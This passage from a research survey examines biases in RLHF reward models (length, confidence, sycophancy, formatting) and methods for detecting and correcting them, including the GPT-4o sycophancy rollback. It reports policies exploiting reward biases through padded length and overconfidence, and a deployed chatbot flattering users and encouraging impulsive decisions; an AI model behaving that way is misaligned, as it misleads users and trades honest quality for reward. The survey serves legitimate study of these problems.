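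In experiments on several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favour of sycophancy were common and predicted whether sycophancy would increase or decrease. The formula doesn't account for response quality, so a researcher still has to check whether responses improved as the feature spread.

### Length in trained policies

The classic evidence that training pushes policies towards a surface feature is about length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three preference datasets, then trained policies on the reward models' scores using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Lengths in the table are in tokens.

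| Dataset | How often the longer answer won | Average length in the data | Policy's average length, before → after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (questions and answers) | 55.7% | 169 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 59.6% | 236 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD (conversation) | 63.1% | 45 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

After training, all three policies wrote longer answers than the average in their preference data. On WebGPT, people's slight preference for longer answers was enough to make the policy's answers more than double in length. To estimate how much of the gain in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped responses by length into 20-token bands and compared scores before and after training within each band. The 2% figure is rough because few WebGPT responses from before and after training fell in the same bands. A second run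 with a stronger penalty, where the lengths overlapped more, gave 15%.

It is harder to tell whether the longer answers were better. Language-model judges preferred the trained WebGPT policy's answers to the starting policy's 58% of the time. A policy trained only to approach a target length won 56% of the time. But the longest of eight drafts from the starting policy won only 48% of the time, so extra length alone wasn't enough to raise the win rate.

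Singhal and colleagues also balanced the preference data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, then trained new reward models and policies. On Stack, the new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and the judges preferred them 57% of the time. Judges tend to favour length, so this is good evidence that the original policy's extra length was not improving its answers. On RLCD, the new policy's answers averaged 82 tokens instead of 94, and the judges preferred them only 44% of the time. Some of the extra length may have been useful there, but balancing also discards data and could have made the reward model worse in other ways.

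### Confidence in trained policies

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added either a high confidence score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to identical answers from RewardBench. Reward models consistently preferred the high score, even on answers that people had rejected. One of these models was ArmoRM. Nadaf measured a cosine of only 0.062 between its confidence direction and the average of its weights, so a weak alignment with that average doesn't rule out a clear preference.

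They then trained policies under several conditions. These are the results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, when the model answered without reasoning first:

| Policy | Calibration error | AUROC of stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 20.8% | 0.589 | 71.8% |
| Ordinary prompts, original reward model | 17.3% | 0.582 | 76.4% |
| Some prompts ask for confidence, original reward model | 22.2% | 0.511 | 77.5% |
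| Some prompts ask for confidence, corrected reward model | 12.1% | 0.557 | 77.1% |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. An AUROC of 0.5 means the policy's stated confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Training on ordinary prompts barely changed the AUROC. When some training prompts included a request for a confidence score, the policy could earn the bonus directly, and its stated confidence became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

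The last two rows use the same prompts and differ only in the reward model. One uses the original, and the other uses a version that Leng and colleagues retrained to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. This comparison is strong evidence that the original reward model caused the problem. On several of the six datasets, however, the retrained model left Mistral-7B's confidence less informative than the original did.

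A preference measured in a reward model may not show up in a policy trained on it. In a newer experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B for 600 steps, with four random seeds per condition. The policy's stated confidence and accuracy both stayed at their original levels, even though this reward model strongly penalised hedging in Fein and colleagues' tests. The starting policy may have rarely hedged, leaving little room for change, or the two studies may have measured different kinds of confidence.

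Lamparth and colleagues subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the policy overconfident and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU didn't change. The researchers call this kind of side effect reward bias substitution, in which suppressing one feature redirects the training pressure onto a related one. There may also be a simpler mechanism, since hedges take up tokens. At 4 points per 100 tokens, dropping a ten-token hedge raises the reward by 0.4 points even if the reward model's score doesn't depend on confidence.

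The reward model was the same with and without the penalty, so its confidence cosine could not have predicted both outcomes. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score computed only on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or lowers true quality. This holds even if the evaluators know the true quality of every response in the set. They recommend testing a correction on at least two policies, by training or best-of-N selection, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness.

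### The GPT-4o rollback

A deployed chatbot showed a similar pattern. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

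Measuring one reward model may not be enough when training combines several signals. Suppose the primary signal subtracts 2 points for flattery and the ratings signal adds 1. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings signal has the rest, flattery lowers the combined reward by 1.4 points. If the primary signal has 30%, flattery raises the combined reward by 0.1 points, which gives the policy a reason to flatter even though neither signal has changed. To find such a bias, developers have to measure the score gap on the combined reward.

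The update did well in offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The case is evidence that optimisation can amplify agreement in a real product. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish results for each change separately.

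### Has anyone predicted what a policy would learn?

No published study appears to have used reward alignment to predict what a policy later learned. Shapira and colleagues come closest, but they predicted changes in sycophancy from reward gaps between responses, not from directions in the activations. Fein and colleagues used directions to change which drafts best-of-N selection picks, but didn't train a policy on the corrected scores. Nadaf lists the relevant experiments as future work, including one that would remove a concept from the reward head and check whether a policy trained with the edited reward model stops pursuing it.

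A direct test would use perhaps a dozen features and several reward models, because the features overlap and results from a single model are far from independent. Before training, the researcher would record each feature's cosine, its score gap on matched pairs, and its reward gap across the policy's own drafts, and publish the predictions. After training, the researcher would measure how much each feature had grown and ask independent judges whether the answers had improved. If the two gaps predicted the growth just as well without the cosine, developers could forecast exploitation from scores alone.

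## What do other methods find that concept directions miss?

A concept direction can only measure a feature that someone has already named, because researchers have to write pairs for it. It therefore misses any favoured feature that nobody suspects. Other methods reduce the need to name features first, to different degrees, and some have found preferences that neither published list of concepts includes, such as a preference for vague answers.

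### Changing one feature and comparing scores

Comparing the scores of altered responses needs no access to weights or activations, but the researcher still has to name the feature.

Changing one feature of a response without changing others is hard. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this by adding typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review to switch whether it began with a vowel. The reward model FsfairX scored one review that began with a vowel at −7.6 and its rewrite at −5.6. Starting with a vowel therefore seemed to lower the score by 2 points, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos.

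The remedy is to rewrite each text twice. When GPT-4o turned the new version back into one that began with a vowel, the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gives the correct effect of zero. Across the dataset, adding more typos left this estimate near zero but made the single-rewrite estimate increasingly negative. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

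A researcher can build concept directions in the same way. They rewrite a response to remove the feature, giving $y'$, then rewrite $y'$ to restore it, giving $y''$, and average $h(y'') - h(y')$ over many responses. Any polish that the rewriter adds in both rewrites cancels. The correction fails if the rewriter's side effects depend on the instruction, for example if it adds detail when asked to add confidence and cuts detail when asked to remove confidence.

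Reber and colleagues used double rewriting and found that length affected the scores of several leading reward models much less than a simple comparison of long and short responses suggested. They conclude that much of the apparent length bias may come from other differences between those responses.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used the same technique to compare reward models with people. They added length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness to answers, using 100 questions per feature. Three people judged each pair of answers. One of the four reward models was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the model used in both concept-direction studies.

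On average, the reward models chose the longer version 60% of the time and people chose it 34% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 48% and 21%. The models chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs.

The preference for list structure was by far the strongest, at 89.5%, but people chose the structured version about as often. Skywork's reward alignment of 0.36 for formatting may therefore reflect a preference that people share. A cosine or score gap cannot show this without human judgements.

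The human judgements were noisy, however. The annotators scored 72% for length and 74% for flattery on the paper's measure of agreement, where three people choosing at random would average 75%. For these features, the difference in overall rates is better evidence than disagreement on individual pairs. Agreement on vagueness was higher, at 86%, but the researchers did that annotation themselves. The paper's printed instruction for removing list structure is also a copy of the one for removing flattery. This is probably a mistake in the appendix, but if the researchers used that instruction, the pairs meant to isolate list structure don't do so.

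### Learning directions without labels

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Nobody labels the features during training, so a researcher works out afterwards what each one represents, usually from the texts that activate it most strongly.

An early application of autoencoders to learning from feedback used small language models instead of reward models. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues trained three models to write positive text about films, then used GPT-4 to pick out the autoencoder features that seemed related to this goal. Switching those features off lowered the average reward from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, but left the third at 1.43. Marks and colleagues warn that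 an autoencoder can learn features that the network doesn't use.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built an autoencoder into a new reward model, called SARM. They attached it halfway up a Llama-3 model, discarded the later layers, and calculated the score as

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. In the 8-billion-parameter version, at most 192 of 65,536 features contribute to any one score, and anyone can read their weights.

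GPT-4o labelled one of SARM's positively weighted features "calculations and programming". Two of the feature's three published example texts end with a final answer in a box, so it may partly track that layout. To test this, a researcher could write pairs of solutions with and without the box and build a concept direction from them. Unlike SARM's weights, which apply only to SARM, the pairs would also work on other reward models.

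*SteerRM* applies autoencoders to existing reward models, using ready-made dictionaries for the language model the reward models were built from. It still starts from a named surface feature, in this case Markdown formatting. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one formatted and one not. The method ranks autoencoder features by how strongly and consistently they respond to the formatting, then sets the top ten to zero.

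The test was RM-Bench. In its Hard comparisons the wrong answer has the better formatting, and in its Easy ones the right answer does. Across six reward models, Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average and Easy accuracy fell by 5.1. When both answers had the same formatting, accuracy fell by 1.0. We would expect these changes if the models relied less on formatting, though overall accuracy rose by only about half a point.

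Most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3. The dictionaries fit the reward models badly after the first ten layers, so this approach can't yet examine the final activation, which the reward head takes as input. Even in the early layers, replacing an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction changed the score by roughly 0.65 to 1.14 points with no features removed. The automatic descriptions can also mislead. One described its feature as marking "key features or attributes", but the feature's example texts show that it responds to the double asterisks that make text bold.

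A researcher with a dictionary that fitted the last layer could split a concept direction into its parts. In the toy network from earlier sections, whose reward head is (1, 2, 2), the confidence pairs with better-written positives had an average difference of (2.5, −0.5, 0.5). A dictionary with separate features for confidence and quality would divide this into (2, −1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The first part adds nothing to the score and the second adds all 2.5 points, which would show that the model was rewarding quality. With existing dictionaries, the researcher could instead switch off formatting features in early layers and measure how much the formatting direction's score gap shrinks at the last layer.

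### Scoring every possible word

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every token in each reward model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This let them avoid choosing features. It produced about 128,000 scores for each Llama-based model and 256,000 for each Gemma-based one. Their ten reward models included ArmoRM and the same Skywork model.

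Two models from one developer ranked words quite differently. The first gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", while the second put "freedom" first. The second also scored "homosexuals" at −11.31, lower than "jihadists" at −11.06 and most fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues suspect that harmlessness training data mention some groups mainly in rejected responses. A researcher with a list of stylistic concepts would have had no reason to look for low scores on the names of groups.

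The rankings also showed a preference for common words. It appeared in all ten models when the question was about the best thing ever, and in seven when it was about the worst. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the preference remained in two models for "best" and eight for "worst". *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) extends the exhaustive search with controlled training experiments to trace such biases to the underlying language model.

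Scoring one-word answers can't show whether a reward model prefers a certain length, layout or tone, and a word may score differently inside a paragraph. Researchers could use concept directions to test for the second problem. They could write pairs of full answers that differ only in the group they mention, or only in whether they use common words or rarer synonyms, and check whether the score gap found with single words persists. They could also check whether word frequency confounds existing pairs, since formal or technical versions tend to use rarer words.

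### Proposing explanations in words

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain a reward model's choices. This explainer reads two responses to a prompt and suggests behaviours that might have earned one of them the higher score, such as restating the question before answering. Another language model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A behaviour passes if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The researchers use these results to train the explainer to suggest behaviours that pass.

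Testing what happens when a behaviour is added and when it is removed partly guards against the rewriting problem. If the rewriter improves every response it edits, an irrelevant behaviour will tend to pass the first test but fail the second. For FsfairX, 48% of the best explainer's suggestions passed both tests on 300 new pairs of responses, compared with 36% for GPT-4o and 21% for a method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. Even the trained explainer was wrong about half the time, so the tests are essential to the method.

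He and colleagues identified six suspected biases from just 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. Padding and polished language were familiar. Others were more specific, such as repeating details from the user's message, mentioning uses beyond the request, and adding a precise range of uncertainty. Assertive wording was also on the list, so this reward model may favour both firm statements and numerical caveats. A single scale from hesitant to confident would hide that combination. This may be relevant to Nadaf's finding of positive alignments for both confidence and hedging, although Nadaf studied a different model.

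The researchers tried to correct the biases by adding each behaviour to rejected responses and retraining the reward model to keep preferring the better answer. This raised RM-Mistral's accuracy on a reward-hacking benchmark from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so only 2.5 of the 8.5 points came from targeting the biases.

The edited responses could also serve as contrastive pairs. Averaging their activation differences would give a direction for each behaviour, and a developer could remove that direction without retraining. But if the developer kept only the edits that changed the score as predicted, the reward alignment would be uninformative, as with Liu and colleagues' error directions.

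### How the methods compare

| Method | What it needs | Who names the feature | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept direction | Activations, reward head, pairs | Researcher | A vector to measure and remove |
| Altered responses | Scores, a rewriter | Researcher | A score gap to compare with people's choices |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, a trained dictionary | Researcher or language model, after training | Features to inspect or switch off |
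| Token scoring | Scores for the whole vocabulary | Researcher, after seeing the ranking | A ranked list of words |
| RewardExplainer | Scores, a rewriter, a trained explainer | Explainer | Tested descriptions and edited responses |

No published study appears to have run all of these methods on the same reward model. *SteerRM* comes closest to a direct comparison. In its tests, subtracting the mean difference between formatted and plain responses reduced average accuracy on RM-Bench from about 70% to 52%, while switching off autoencoder features left it at 70%.

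*SteerRM* subtracts the same mean-difference vector $d$ from every response, whereas nulling removes however much of the direction each response contains. At the last layer, apart from the effects of normalisation, subtracting $d$ would lower every score by $w \cdot d$ and leave the rankings unchanged. *SteerRM* subtracts at several earlier layers, and the residual stream carries each subtraction forward, so the total can far exceed the original difference.

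The results for one Skywork model look like such an overcorrection. Its accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% on Easy comparisons and rose from 47.3% to 81.5% on Hard ones, so it chose the plainer response about 80% of the time. The experiment shows that this form of subtraction works badly, but it doesn't show that autoencoder features are better than nulling. Fein and colleagues' nulling at the final layer reduced accuracy only slightly, though they tested other features and used another benchmark.

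Separate studies of the Skywork model can be compared more loosely. The formatting and verbosity directions had positive alignments, and Bharadwaj and colleagues' four reward models, taken together, preferred structured and longer answers. The sycophancy direction had a negative alignment, and those reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did. Neither concept-direction study included vagueness or jargon.

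Concept directions still have advantages when a researcher already has a feature in mind. Fein and colleagues emphasise that their method needs little labelled data and extends easily to new biases. Eldagla and colleagues built mostly stable directions from about 50 pairs per concept. By contrast, when *SteerRM* used 50 pairs instead of 500, only three of its ten selected features stayed the same, and average accuracy fell by 3.9 points instead of rising by 1.2. A concept direction also needs no dictionary or trained explainer. Developers can subtract it during scoring, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues and He and colleagues had to retrain their reward models to correct the biases they found.
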